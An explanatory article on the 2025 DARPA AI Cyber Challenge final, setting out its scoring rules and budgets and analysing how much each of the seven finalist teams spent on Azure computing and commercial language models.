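# What the AI Cyber Challenge finalists spent on cloud computing and language models

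## How the 2025 final worked and what each team could spend

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a competition for computer programs that find and repair security flaws in software without human help. The organizers call such a program a cyber reasoning system (CRS). The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research arm of the US military, ran the competition from 2023 to 2025 with the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H). Forty-two teams entered, and a semifinal in August 2024 reduced the field to seven. Their systems competed in a scored round that began on June 26, 2025. DARPA announced the results on August 8 at DEF CON, an annual hacker convention, and awarded the top three teams $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

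Each finalist could spend $85,000 on machines rented from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and $50,000 on calls to commercial large language models during the scored round. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) barred teams from accessing their own machines once the round opened, so their software had to allocate the money as work came in.

### What a system had to do

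Each challenge project was a code base, or one change to a code base, that the organizers sent to every system with a deadline. The code came from real open-source programs in C and Java, including curl, which transfers data over the internet, Wireshark, which records and displays network traffic, and PDFBox, a library for handling PDF files. The organizers planted flaws in most of these programs. In *AIxCC curl details* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025), curl's maintainer describes how they did this in his project.

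Accounts of what they planted differ a little. One finalist, in Trail of Bits' *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC’s scored round is underway!* (2025), described the flaws as often being real historical ones that the organizers had put back. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe most of them as new flaws, written by hand on the pattern of old ones so that a language model could not recall the answer from its training data. The second account is probably the better one. Zhang and colleagues had the organizers' database, and several of them work for Kudu Dynamics, the company that organized the competition. (Others belonged to three of the finalist teams, which is worth remembering wherever the study compares teams.)

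Each scored project came with one or more harnesses, small programs that feed test inputs to the code being tested. A flaw counted as a vulnerability only if some input to a harness made the code crash. The standard way to look for such inputs is fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs until one of them crashes it. Plain fuzzing needs a lot of processor time but no language model, so teams could pay for it from the Azure budget alone. Projects varied widely in how much there was to fuzz. The video decoder dav1d had one harness, while nDPI, a library that classifies network traffic, had 55. Code size ranged from 16,000 lines in libexif to 4.9 million in Wireshark.

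In a full scan, the system had 12 hours to search a whole code base. In a delta scan, it received a code base plus one proposed change and had six hours to find flaws that the change introduced or exposed. A flaw had to cause a crash with the change applied but not before. Faulty code that sat unused in the old version counted if the change altered a setting that switched it on.

The organizers released 16 full scans and 32 delta scans that counted toward the score, in seven phases over 142.7 hours. A system could face at most eight scans at once, according to *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the winning team's technical report.

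### How the points worked

A system could earn points with four kinds of submission.

| Submission | What the system had to supply | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability (PoV) | An input that reproducibly triggers a vulnerability through a harness | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | A code change that removes the vulnerability and still passes the functional tests | 3 to 6 |
| SARIF assessment | A verdict on whether a static-analysis warning is correct | 0.5 to 1 |
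| Bundle | A link between a PoV, patch or SARIF assessment concerning the same vulnerability | −7 to 7 |

SARIF is a standard file format for warnings from static analyzers, which inspect code without running it. The organizers sent 13 such warnings during the round, of which eight were correct and five were false.

The scoring weights reflected the developer effort that each type of submission saved, so a patch earned three times as many points as a PoV. A team could submit a patch without having its own PoV. The patch then had to withstand every crashing input that any team or the organizers had for that vulnerability, in a test run only after the deadline.

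The ranges in the table come from a time-decay rule. The organizers multiplied the full value of a PoV, a patch or an assessment by

τ = 0.5 + (time remaining) / (2 × total time)

so an immediate submission earned full value and one at the deadline earned half. Take a patch that a system sends three hours into a 12-hour full scan. Nine hours remain, τ is 0.5 + 9/24 = 0.875, and the patch earns 6 × 0.875 = 5.25 points. For a SARIF assessment the clock started when the warning went out. The rule put a price on thrift: a team that held machines back to save money lost points on whatever it then found late.

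Bundles had no separate decay, but their value fell as the value of their contents decayed. A correct bundle earned half the combined value of its PoV and patch, plus a bonus for linking them to one of the SARIF warnings (1 point with a PoV, 2 with a patch, 3 with both), for a maximum of 0.5 × (2 + 6) + 3 = 7 points. Bundling therefore earned teams more points for work that had already scored, but a bundle with a wrong link lost them the amount it would otherwise have earned. These rules imply that one vulnerability was worth up to 2 + 6 + 4 = 12 points to a team without a SARIF warning, and up to 2 + 6 + 1 + 7 = 16 with one.

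Finally, the organizers scaled a system's total on each project by an accuracy multiplier,

1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the accurate share of the submissions that counted on that project. If half of them were wrong, r is 0.5, the multiplier is 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.9375, and the system lost about 6% of its points there. At 90% accuracy the loss was a hundredth of one percent. The first version of the rules was a good deal harsher. In March, AIxCC's *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) had the multiplier as 1 − (r − 1)², which takes away 25% at the same r of 0.5, and it treated duplicate PoVs as errors. The June version left duplicate PoVs out of the accuracy count. Both changes made extra attempts cheaper in points, and so gave a team with unused model credit more reason to spend it on them.

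### The seven finalists

In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Carney, DARPA's program manager for the competition, showed the scoreboard at the award ceremony. The table adds the system names from AIxCC's *Open Source Archive*.

| Team | System | PoV | Patch | SARIF | Bundle | Accuracy penalty (derived) | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Atlantis | 79.71 | 171.10 | 5.99 | 136.38 | −0.42 | 392.76 |
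| Trail of Bits | Buttercup | 52.49 | 101.21 | 1.00 | 65.29 | −0.64 | 219.35 |
| Theori | RoboDuck | 58.12 | 110.34 | 4.97 | 53.57 | −16.32 | 210.68 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | Fuzzing Brain | 54.81 | 77.60 | 6.52 | 28.28 | −13.51 | 153.70 |
| Shellphish | Artiphishell | 47.94 | 54.31 | 8.47 | 25.29 | −0.12 | 135.89 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | Bug Buster | 70.37 | 14.22 | 9.80 | 10.97 | −0.33 | 105.03 |
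| Lacrosse | Lacrosse | 1.68 | 5.43 | 0.00 | 3.62 | −1.14 | 9.59 |

The penalty column is the final score minus the sum of the four columns before it. Theori's four columns add up to 227.00, so its penalty is 210.68 − 227.00 = −16.32. The results match the penalties that Zhang and colleagues list from the competition database. If no team had been penalized, Theori would have finished second, ahead of Trail of Bits at 219.99.

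Team Atlanta brought together Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, KAIST and POSTECH. Trail of Bits is a small New York security company, and Theori's team came from the United States and South Korea. Of the other four, Zhang and colleagues classify Lacrosse as an industry team and the other three as academic.

The scores are an imperfect measure of skill, which matters when comparing teams' spending per point. 42-b3yond-6ug earned more points from PoVs than any team except the winner, but almost none from patches. According to the team's own analysis, it lost most of the patch points it could have earned because of a bug in how its system submitted patches.

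### The budgets

Three unscored exhibition rounds preceded the scored round so that teams and organizers could find faults in their systems. Budgets grew over the rounds. Kim and colleagues give the terms of all four.

| Round (2025) | Model credit | Azure | Challenge projects | Delta-scan window | Full-scan window | Most at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhibition 1, April 1 | $10,000 | $20,000 | 2 | 48 hours | none held | 2 |
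| Exhibition 2, May 6 | $10,000 | $20,000 | 15 | 8 hours | 24 hours | 4 |
| Exhibition 3, June 5 | $30,000 | $50,000 | 30 | 6 hours | 12 hours | 8 |
| Scored round, June 26 | $50,000 | $85,000 | 55 (53 by DARPA's count) | 6 hours | 12 hours | 8 |

This makes $135,000 per team for the scored round and 7 × $135,000 = $945,000 for all seven (derived), of which they used about $359,000 according to Carney. The budget was larger than in Exhibition 3, but there were also more projects, so each team had slightly less to spend per project on average, $135,000 / 53 = $2,547 compared with $80,000 / 30 = $2,667 (both derived). DARPA set one total for the round and no limit per project, so a system could spend any share of the total on a single hard project. Teams could also plan ahead, because the organizers had promised to announce the budgets and the number of projects at least 30 days before the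 round.

The semifinal, by contrast, limited each challenge to four hours and $100 of model calls on a fixed set of virtual machines, according to Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup*. The final's model credit works out to $50,000 / 48 = $1,042 per scored project (derived), about ten times as much. Trail of Bits, writing during the exhibition rounds, also contrasted $100 with "$1,000 or more", but its larger figure appears to combine model credit and Azure money: $30,000 spread over the maximum of 30 projects then expected is exactly $1,000. Both comparisons give a ratio of about ten, but only the first compares model budgets alone.

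Section 3.10.3 of the June scoring guide sets out what each budget covered. All costs on a team's Azure subscription for the round counted against its Azure budget. The model budget covered calls to commercial language-model services on the organizers' approved list, at the providers' public prices. Teams could also train their own language models but had to host them on Azure, so the Azure budget covered some AI costs as well as ordinary computing. Team Atlanta, for example, set aside 64 processor cores on Azure GPU machines for a model it had fine-tuned to help with patches.

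The organizers calculated model use from telemetry, the logs of activity and model calls that each system sent them during the round. The model figures therefore depend on what the systems reported.

Once a team had exhausted either budget, no later submission counted toward its score, even if the other budget was still nearly full. Leaving money unspent carried no direct penalty. A cautious team therefore had good reason to leave a margin in both budgets, which may account for some of the unused money.

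AIxCC's March guide required teams to open their own accounts with the model providers, pay the bills and claim the money back up to a ceiling. The organizers also warned that nothing would stop a system when it reached a limit, so each team had to build its own cutoff. In the June version, the organizers supplied the access keys and removed the warning, but they did not specify whether a key would stop working at $50,000. Team Atlanta, for one, routed all its model calls through a single proxy that kept the total within budget.

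DARPA did not cap the number of model queries. The only limits were the providers' rate limits, which restrict how many requests a customer may send and how many tokens (word fragments, the unit in which providers measure and price text) the models may take in and produce each minute. A system with eight projects open at once can reach these limits well before it runs out of money. Kim and colleagues found that OpenAI's limits (10,000 requests and 30 million tokens a minute) and Google's (2,000 requests and 8 million tokens) were sufficient, but Anthropic's standard limits (200,000 input tokens and 80,000 output tokens) were too low.

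The organizers negotiated higher limits. For Claude Sonnet 4 they rose to 1.5 million input and 275,000 output tokens a minute, and for the larger Claude Opus 4 to 875,000 and 175,000. Kim and colleagues say the limits rose more than four times. The increases calculated from their numbers are that large for input (7.5 times for Sonnet 4, 4.4 times for Opus 4) but not for output (3.4 and 2.2 times). Some older models gained less or nothing. The input limit they list for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 125,000 tokens a minute, is below the standard figure they quote. Even with the higher limits, Team Atlanta rationed tokens per minute among the parts of its system so that no one part could use up what the others needed.

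The organizers paid for the Azure subscriptions and provided the model keys, but it is less clear who ultimately paid for the model calls. DARPA thanked Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) for credits toward development and the semifinal, but named no donor for the $50,000 that each team could spend in the scored round.

### How many projects and how many vulnerabilities

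Any cost per project or per vulnerability needs a count to divide by, and the published counts disagree.

Sources differ on whether the final had 48, 53 or 55 challenge projects. Zhang and colleagues count 48 scored projects from 24 code bases, plus five that came without harnesses, for a total of 53. Four of those five came from code bases outside the 24, which brings the number of code bases to 28. Carney's slide also gives 53 projects and 28 code bases. Kim and colleagues count 55 projects, with one more full scan and one more delta scan, and give the number of code bases as 30 in one place and 28 in another. They do not explain the difference, but they may have used the numbers announced before the round. The safer total is 53, because both the organizers' data and DARPA's slide support it.

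Cost per project is best given two ways, divided by all 53 projects and, for scored work, by the 48 that could earn points, because no one has published how much the systems spent on the other five. Those five had no harnesses, and under the June rules they had no budget of their own, so whatever a system spent on them came out of the same $135,000.

The final had 63 planted vulnerabilities. Carney's slides gave the number as 70, of which the systems found 54 (77%) and patched 43 (61%). DARPA later added a note to its results release that the competition's administrator had put the number at 63 after further review. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* carries a similar correction. The counts of 54 and 43 did not change, so the shares rose to 86% found and 68% patched. Neither agency explained the difference between the two totals.

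DARPA's corrected release contains two potentially misleading errors. DARPA wrote that the systems found 54 vulnerabilities in "63 challenges", but 63 is the number of vulnerabilities, not projects. It also wrote that the systems patched 68% "of the vulnerabilities identified", but that figure is 43 of all 63 vulnerabilities. The systems patched 80% of the 54 they identified (43/54, derived).

Forty of the planted vulnerabilities were in C code and 23 were in Java. Wireshark alone had 12, while seven of the 24 scored code bases, including OpenSSL, had none. On those seven, a system could earn PoV and patch points only by finding a flaw that nobody had planted.

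Teams also scored points for finding real flaws. Kim and colleagues credit Team Atlanta with 43 of 70 vulnerabilities, 42-b3yond-6ug with 41 and Theori with 34. These numbers match the correct PoVs in the competition database. Theori, for example, had 55 counted PoVs, of which 61.8% were correct, and 55 × 0.618 ≈ 34 (derived). Because a correct PoV could concern either a real or a planted flaw, the team counts probably include both, which makes them unreliable as shares of 70 or of 63.

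The count of real vulnerabilities has grown since the final. In August 2025 DARPA reported 18, six in C and 12 in Java, with 11 patched. Maintainers of the affected project had found and fixed one of the six C vulnerabilities in parallel. In 2026 Zhang and colleagues counted 25 vulnerabilities across ten projects, with 12 patched. After the competition, OpenSSF, the Linux Foundation's body for open-source security, brought in outside specialists to close out these bugs. The news aggregator daily.dev gives 27 confirmed in its summary of OpenSSF's account. The increase probably reflects continued checking of submissions from the same round, though none of these sources reconciles its figure with the earlier ones. The best-documented count for calculating cost per vulnerability is 25, and using the August 2025 count of 18 gives a higher figure for the same spending.

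## What each team spent

According to the organizers' records, most teams spent far less than their $135,000 budget in the scored round. Team Atlanta spent the most, about $103,300. Lacrosse spent about $7,800.

Kim and colleagues published spending, query and token figures for all seven teams, and Zhang and colleagues give almost identical dollar amounts. The two budget shares are calculated by dividing a team's spending by $85,000 for Azure or $50,000 for language models.

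| Team | Azure | Models | Total | Azure budget used | Model budget used | Queries | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | $73.9K | $29.4K | $103.3K | 87% | 59% | 696,500 | 4.09B | 641.6M |
| Trail of Bits | $18.5K | $21.1K | $39.6K | 22% | 42% | 613,900 | 12.83B | 402.2M |
| Theori | $20.3K | $11.5K | $31.8K | 24% | 23% | 187,600 | 2.09B | 112.5M |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | $63.2K | $12.2K | $75.4K | 74% | 24% | 122,900 | 0.42B | 85.4M |
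| Shellphish | $54.9K | $2.9K | $57.8K | 65% | 6% | 301,000 | 4.69B | 205.1M |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $38.7K | $1.1K | $39.8K | 46% | 2% | 37,500 | 0.10B | 74.4M |
| Lacrosse | $7.1K | $0.6K | $7.8K | 8% | 1% | 70,700 | 0.25B | 9.6M |
| All seven (derived) | $276.6K | $78.8K | $355.5K | 46% | 23% | 2.03M | 24.46B | 1.53B |

The $0.6K for Lacrosse's models comes from Zhang and colleagues. Kim and colleagues report $0.7K, and Trail of Bits (2025) reports $631 in its own version of the spending table. Some rows and columns add up to $100 more or less than their listed totals because of rounding.

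Most of the money went to cloud computing. Carney attributed $82,000 of the $359,000 total to models, which leaves $277,000 for Azure, or 77% (derived). The team figures add up to almost exactly the same amount for Azure and about $3,000 less for models.

Together the teams used 38% of the $945,000 available ($359,000 / $945,000, derived). No team exhausted either budget, so the overall limits did not stop any team from doing more. Team Atlanta came closest, with about $11,100 of its Azure money left. Five of the seven teams used less than a quarter of their model credit. Several systems divided their credit into smaller caps by project or by component, and these systems could still reach one of those caps.

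Spending on models varied much more between teams than spending on machines. The largest Azure bill was about ten times the smallest, while the largest model bill was about 47 times the smallest ($29,400 / $631, derived). Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits together accounted for 64% of all model spending. Trail of Bits was the only team to spend more on models than on machines. 42-b3yond-6ug spent the smallest share of its bill on models, at 3%.

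The token counts need more caution than the dollar amounts. Zhang and colleagues took their token data from the telemetry, which was incomplete, and they treat it as a lower bound. The counts in the table probably come from the same logs. Dividing model spend by tokens suggests that the gaps were uneven:

| Team | Model spend per million tokens, input and output together (derived) |
|---|---|
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | $24.35 |
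| 42-b3yond-6ug | $6.43 |
| Team Atlanta | $6.21 |
| Theori | $5.22 |
| Lacrosse | $2.46 |
| Trail of Bits | $1.59 |
| Shellphish | $0.59 |

For Team Atlanta, for example, the calculation is $29,400 / (4,090 million + 641.6 million tokens) = $6.21 per million tokens. Some of the spread is real, because models differ in price and providers charge less for input than for output. But the top and bottom teams both spent most of their model money with Anthropic, so the 41-fold difference is hard to explain by their choice of models. The top team's telemetry probably missed many calls. Shellphish's logs were unusually complete, and DARPA gave the team an award for "Best Telemetry".

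### Which companies received the model money

The next table combines Zhang and colleagues' figures for each provider with each team's "Top 3 LLMs used" from Carney's slides. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and OpenAI makes the GPT models, o3 and o4-mini.

| Team | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | DARPA's "top 3" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | $20.0K | $6.6K | $2.8K | o4-mini, GPT-4o, o3 |
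| Trail of Bits | $20.6K | $0.6K | none | Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 |
| Theori | $3.1K | $8.2K | $0.2K | o3, Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | $7.5K | $3.1K | $1.6K | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 |
| Shellphish | $2.6K | $0.4K | none | Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $0.7K | $0.4K | none | GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
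| Lacrosse | $0.3K | $0.4K | under $0.1K | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o mini |
| All seven (derived) | $54.8K | $19.7K | $4.6K | |

Anthropic received 69% of the money spent on language models, OpenAI 25% and Google 6% (derived). Team Atlanta also spent less than $100 on models from xAI. Anthropic's lead came mostly from Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits, which spent $40,600 of the $54,800 it received. The other five teams split their money much more evenly, spending $14,200 on Anthropic's models and $12,500 on OpenAI's. Theori spent more than twice as much on OpenAI's models as on Anthropic's.

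All three models on DARPA's list for Team Atlanta are OpenAI's, although 68% of the team's model spending ($20,000 of $29,400, derived) went to Anthropic. Carney's slides do not include the criterion DARPA used for ranking.

DARPA probably ranked the models by queries or tokens, and almost certainly not by spend. The three OpenAI models together cost Team Atlanta at most $6,600, so the cheapest of them cost at most $2,200. If the ranking were by spend, no Claude model could have cost more than that, and the team would have needed at least ten Claude models to spend $20,000 on them (20,000 / 2,200 = 9.1, derived). Kim and colleagues list rate limits for only seven Claude models in the final. Counting either queries or tokens would favor a cheap model that a system calls constantly over an expensive one that it saves for harder jobs.

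Kim and colleagues appear to have relied on the same ranking, since the models they list are exactly those on DARPA's slides. They write that Team Atlanta used "more powerful" models on average (o4-mini, GPT-4o and o3) while Trail of Bits used cheaper ones (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1), and they suggest that this may have helped their results. The comparison leaves out Team Atlanta's Claude calls, although the team spent about as much on Claude as Trail of Bits did.

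It is also doubtful that the models on Team Atlanta's list were the stronger ones for this work. *All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain*, a retrospective talk by Huang, Sheng and colleagues, gives results for eight commercial models that their team ran on 19 delta scans with its own system.

| Model | PoVs (of 19) | Patches (of 19) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18 | 19 | 18 min 29 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18 | 19 | 22 min 3 s |
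| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18 | 19 | 25 min 17 s |
| Claude Opus 4 | 18 | 19 | 32 min 58 s |
| o3-pro | 18 | 16 | 39 min 58 s |
| o4-mini | 18 | 15 | 19 min 51 s |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15 | 11 | 28 min 12 s |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 7 | 20 min 43 s |

Two of Trail of Bits' three listed models are at the top, and GPT-4o is at the bottom. This was a small test on one system, and most of the models solved nearly everything, so it is a poor guide to how they would compare on harder problems. Still, the results don't support the idea that Team Atlanta's spending on OpenAI bought better models.

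Teams used almost no open models in the final. Zhang and colleagues found that two teams had fine-tuned open models but only Team Atlanta deployed one, and its cost was included in the team's Azure spending. Huang and colleagues extensively tested Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models for parts of their system and decided that the results did not justify a switch. In one test of locating 14 vulnerabilities in the web server nginx, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash found 11, Llama 3.3 70B found eight, and DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.1 70B found seven each.

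### What Team Atlanta planned to spend

Team Atlanta designed Atlantis to use both budgets as fully as possible, and Kim and colleagues published its plan for the whole $50,000 of model credit. The plan reserved $500 for SARIF assessments, a quarter of the remaining $49,500 for patching, and the rest for finding vulnerabilities. Half of the money for finding vulnerabilities was for Atlantis-Multilang, a module that handled both C and Java, and half was for two modules that each specialized in one of those languages.

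| Module | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Total planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilang | $8,839 | $8,839 | $884 | $18,563 |
| C | $2,784 | $3,713 | $2,784 | $9,281 |
| Java | $2,784 | $3,713 | $2,784 | $9,281 |
| Patching | $7,425 | $3,713 | $1,238 | $12,375 |
| SARIF (plus $75 for xAI) | $100 | $75 | $250 | $500 |
| Planned, all modules | $21,933 | $20,052 | $7,940 | $50,000 |
| Spent | $20.0K | $6.6K | $2.8K | $29.4K |
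| Share of plan spent (derived) | 91% | 33% | 35% | 59% |

The team had expected to split its money almost equally between Anthropic and OpenAI, but it spent three times as much on Anthropic as on OpenAI. Anthropic's share of the total was 68%, up from a planned 44%. Nearly two-thirds of the unspent credit ($13,500 of $20,600, derived) had been intended for OpenAI.

At least two modules must have spent less than their OpenAI budgets. The plan gave Multilang $8,839 for OpenAI, but the whole system spent only $6,600 there, so Multilang left at least $2,200 unused (derived). The other modules had $11,200 between them and left at least $4,600 unused (derived).

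The way Atlantis released its money may explain part of this. For each new project, it divided the remaining budget by the number of projects still to come, then gave every module an access key with its own spending cap. Unused money went back into the pool for later projects. This protected the team against running out early, but whatever the last projects left over went unspent. Atlantis also failed silently on both projects based on POI, a Java library for Microsoft Office files, and probably spent little on them.

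Savings on patches are a less likely explanation. The system did limit patching by requesting patches only for PoVs it judged distinct, making at most ten requests for each pairing of a fuzzer with a sanitizer (a tool that detects memory errors and similar faults), and stopping once one of its agents had a valid patch. But the plan assigned 60% of the patching money to Claude, and spending on Claude was close to plan. The simplest explanation is that Team Atlanta overestimated how much its modules would use OpenAI's models.

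With Azure, the team came much closer to its goal of using its full budget. It planned to spend 20% of that budget, or $17,000 (derived), on overhead such as cluster management, networking, monitoring and storage. That is nearly as much as Trail of Bits' entire Azure bill.

### Why the other teams' bills looked so different

#### Trail of Bits

Trail of Bits had the second-largest model bill, even though its system, Buttercup, used models only where conventional tools fell short. It built Buttercup as a series of fixed, well-defined steps. According to Zhang and colleagues, the team avoided high-end reasoning models because it believed mid-tier models would suffice for those steps.

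Buttercup's cheap models kept its cost per token down, but the volume of text it sent them raised its spending. It sent 12.83 billion input tokens, more than the other six systems combined by the recorded counts. Its average query had about 20,900 input tokens, compared with about 5,900 for Team Atlanta (both averages are derived).

Almost all of this money went to Anthropic. Trail of Bits' *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk* names GPT-4.1 as the preferred model for Buttercup's patcher, yet OpenAI's models cost only about $600 for the whole system. Either patching cost very little, or the patcher often fell back on Claude.

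Trail of Bits reports in the same talk that Buttercup used about $1,000 of the $30,000 available in the first exhibition round. That round had two projects, so Buttercup spent about $500 per project, compared with $39,600 / 53 = $747 in the scored round (both derived). Most of the growth in its spending therefore came from having more projects.

Trail of Bits argues that money for models is well spent, since the top two teams spent the most on them. It adds that Theori spent roughly half as much as those two. That estimate is about right for Trail of Bits, since Theori spent 54% as much, but too high for Team Atlanta, where the figure is 39% (both percentages are derived).

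#### Theori

Unlike Trail of Bits, Theori built its system, RoboDuck, around agents, which are language models that can use tools and choose their own next step, and kept fuzzing mainly as a backup. Even so, it spent only $11,500 on models, a little over half as much as Trail of Bits.

Theori (2025) describes how RoboDuck controlled its costs. The system first collected reports of possible flaws, potentially tens of thousands, from a conventional static analyzer, Infer, and from language models that read the code. Most of the reports were false alarms, including about 99.9% of those from Infer.

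RoboDuck filtered these reports in two stages. First, a model rated how likely each report was to be real, for about $0.001 each. An agent that could browse the source code then examined the highest-rated 20%, or as many as the project's spending cap allowed, for about $0.50 each.

For a project with 10,000 reports, rating them all would cost $10, and examining the top 2,000 would cost $1,000. Without the first stage, examining every report would cost $5,000 (derived). The combined cost of $1,010 exceeds an equal share of the model credit, which was $50,000 / 53 = $943 per project (derived), before any work on PoVs or patches. On projects with many reports, the cap therefore probably mattered as much as the rating.

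Theori made two choices that raised its model bill but reduced the points it lost to time decay. Its system ran three models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3) in parallel to write each PoV, and stopped the other two as soon as one succeeded. It also started work on a patch at the same time as the PoV, before it had proof that the flaw was real.

Theori rented a fixed set of machines for builds and fuzzing instead of adding and removing them as work came in. It said this was partly to keep costs predictable, and its $20,300 Azure bill was among the lowest. Theori and Trail of Bits both largely stopped scoring partway through the round, so their low totals may reflect lost work as well as economical design.

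#### All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain

This team also relied mainly on language models, but it spent 84% of its total on Azure ($63,200 / $75,400, derived). Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), published before the results came out and based on interviews with rival teams, estimated that direct model reasoning produced about 90% of this team's PoVs, with fuzzing as a fallback.

Huang and colleagues describe a system that ran in parallel on about 100 virtual machines, most of them workers that each focused on one fuzzing program. The system built up to three fuzzing programs for every harness, each to detect a different type of memory or undefined-behavior error. Each worker tried about ten strategies for finding a PoV and about ten for writing a patch. The system had to run each model-written script and rebuild the project for each candidate patch, so even a design centered on models used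 a lot of processor time.

The team wanted speed, and Huang and colleagues report that almost all of its successful PoVs and patches arrived within 20 minutes.

#### 42-b3yond-6ug

42-b3yond-6ug relied on large-scale fuzzing and used only 2% of its model credit. lkmidas (2025), a core member of the team, explains why in *Two-year Recap*. After the system failed completely on one or two challenges in the semifinal, the team's mentor urged members to use simple methods they knew would work and to make them as stable as possible. Some members wanted to try newer ideas, but the team followed the mentor's advice.

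The resulting system used models for four limited jobs: writing Python scripts that generated starting inputs for the fuzzers, picking suitable collections of existing inputs for unfamiliar projects, writing patches, and assessing SARIF warnings when the system had no matching crash of its own. The script writing may explain why the system's recorded queries averaged about 2,000 output tokens, more than twice any other team's average (derived).

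In the second exhibition round, the team's patching and input-writing components began to hit rate limits. lkmidas says the team then paid more attention to how it divided model use among components and how many copies of each could run at once. By the scored round, the team may have been rationing model use more than it needed to, since it left about $48,900 of its credit unspent in that round.

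The submission bug that lost the team most of its patch points probably had little effect on this bill, because generating a patch with a model cost the same whether or not the patch reached the organizers.

#### Shellphish

Shellphish spent $54,900 on Azure but only $2,900 on models, and at least part of this imbalance was probably a mistake. Zhang and colleagues, citing the team's post-mortem, list a misconfigured model budget among several faults in its system. They do not say how large the error was or whether the budget was set too high or too low, but a budget set too low would fit the small amount spent.

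Other evidence suggests that the team had intended to spend more. Trail of Bits wrote in its preview of the finalists that a sizable portion of Shellphish's model budget went to Grammar Guy, a component that had a model write grammars (formal descriptions of valid input) and refine them based on which code the fuzzer had failed to reach. Even a tenth of the $50,000 credit would have been $5,000, more than Shellphish spent on models for its entire system.

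Shellphish used models heavily during development. UC Santa Barbara's *Open AI 10 Billion Tokens* describes the "massive computational budget" that went into building the team's system. In the scored round, the team spent only about $400 with OpenAI.

The query count is harder to reconcile with a low cap. Shellphish's system made 301,000 queries, the third most of any team, so it was clearly calling models throughout much of the round. Each query cost about one cent, compared with about four cents for Team Atlanta (both derived). Discounts for repeated text could explain some of the low price, but the recorded spend may also be too low.

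The Azure bill is easier to understand. The system had 53 components, which it launched on demand across its machines. Zhang and colleagues judged that this was more components than its developers could keep reliable.

#### Lacrosse

Lacrosse spent little mainly because its system failed. The machine that scheduled its work ran out of memory, and the system never recovered. Most of its model spending went to inexpensive models, which fits its patching method of trying cheap models first and moving to more expensive ones when those failed.

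## Machines in parallel and hours per project

Published times for the final range from under five minutes to 142.7 hours because they measure four different things: the length of the round, the 6- or 12-hour window for each project, core-hours, and the time to a result. Core-hours measure the computing a system used while a project was open; one core-hour is one processor core running for one hour. The time to a result ended when a system submitted a PoV or a patch, usually well before the window closed.

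Cybersecurity Dive reported that DARPA gave each finalist "four hours of cloud compute time", which matches none of these measures. A semifinal challenge lasted four hours, so the publication probably confused the two rounds.

The round was also shorter than some teams had planned for, lasting 142.7 hours, or just under six days. Kim and colleagues estimated Team Atlanta's running costs over ten days, and lkmidas also describes a final of up to ten days.

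### How many projects were open at once

The windows of the 16 full scans and 32 delta scans add up to

16 × 12 + 32 × 6 = 192 + 192 = 384 project-hours.

An average of 2.7 scored projects were open at once during the round (derived from 384 project-hours / 142.7 hours), about a third of the permitted maximum of eight. If the five projects without harnesses had the same windows as the others, they added 30 to 60 project-hours and raised the average to between 2.9 and 3.1 (derived).

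But the load was uneven. According to Zhang and colleagues, the organizers released the projects in each phase together, and Trail of Bits also described "waves" of challenges. If eight projects had always been open, the scored work would have taken 384 / 8 = 48 hours (derived). The number of hours with at least one scored project open is therefore between 48 and 142.7. None of these accounts gives the opening time of each project, so the range can't be narrowed.

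The peak number of projects running at once mattered more to a system's designers than the average, because a system that ran comfortably with three projects could still run out of disk space, memory or model capacity with eight.

### What the 45-minute average measures

Carney's slides gave the average time to patch as 45 minutes in the final, down from two hours in the semifinal. Neither the slides nor DARPA's results release explains when timing began or which patches counted. According to the release, teams "submitted" patches in an average of 45 minutes, which could include incorrect patches.

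In a later remark in DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast episode, Kathleen Fisher, director of the agency's Information Innovation Office, said it took 45 minutes on average "to find, to patch a vulnerability". She may have been correcting herself or may have meant both steps, so it remains unclear what the 45 minutes covers.

The scores provide a check. Because of the time-decay rule, the average points per correct submission show how far into the window those submissions came:

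share of window elapsed = 2 × (1 − average points / full value)

Theori's 20 correct patches, for example, earned 110.34 points, or 5.517 each out of a possible 6. The average patch therefore came 16% of the way through its window (2 × (1 − 5.517 / 6)). The table shows the same calculation for every team, using the scoreboard's points and the number of correct submissions implied by Zhang and colleagues' accuracy figures.

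| Team | Correct PoVs | Average point in window, PoVs (derived) | Correct patches | Average point in window, patches (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 | 15% | 31 | 16% |
| Trail of Bits | 28 | 13% | 19 | 22% |
| Theori | 34 | 29% | 20 | 16% |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 28 | 4% | 14 | 15% |
| Shellphish | 28 | 29% | 11 | 35% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 41 | 28% | 3 | 42% |
| Lacrosse | 1 | 32% | 1 | 19% |
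| All seven | 203 | 20% | 99 | 20% |

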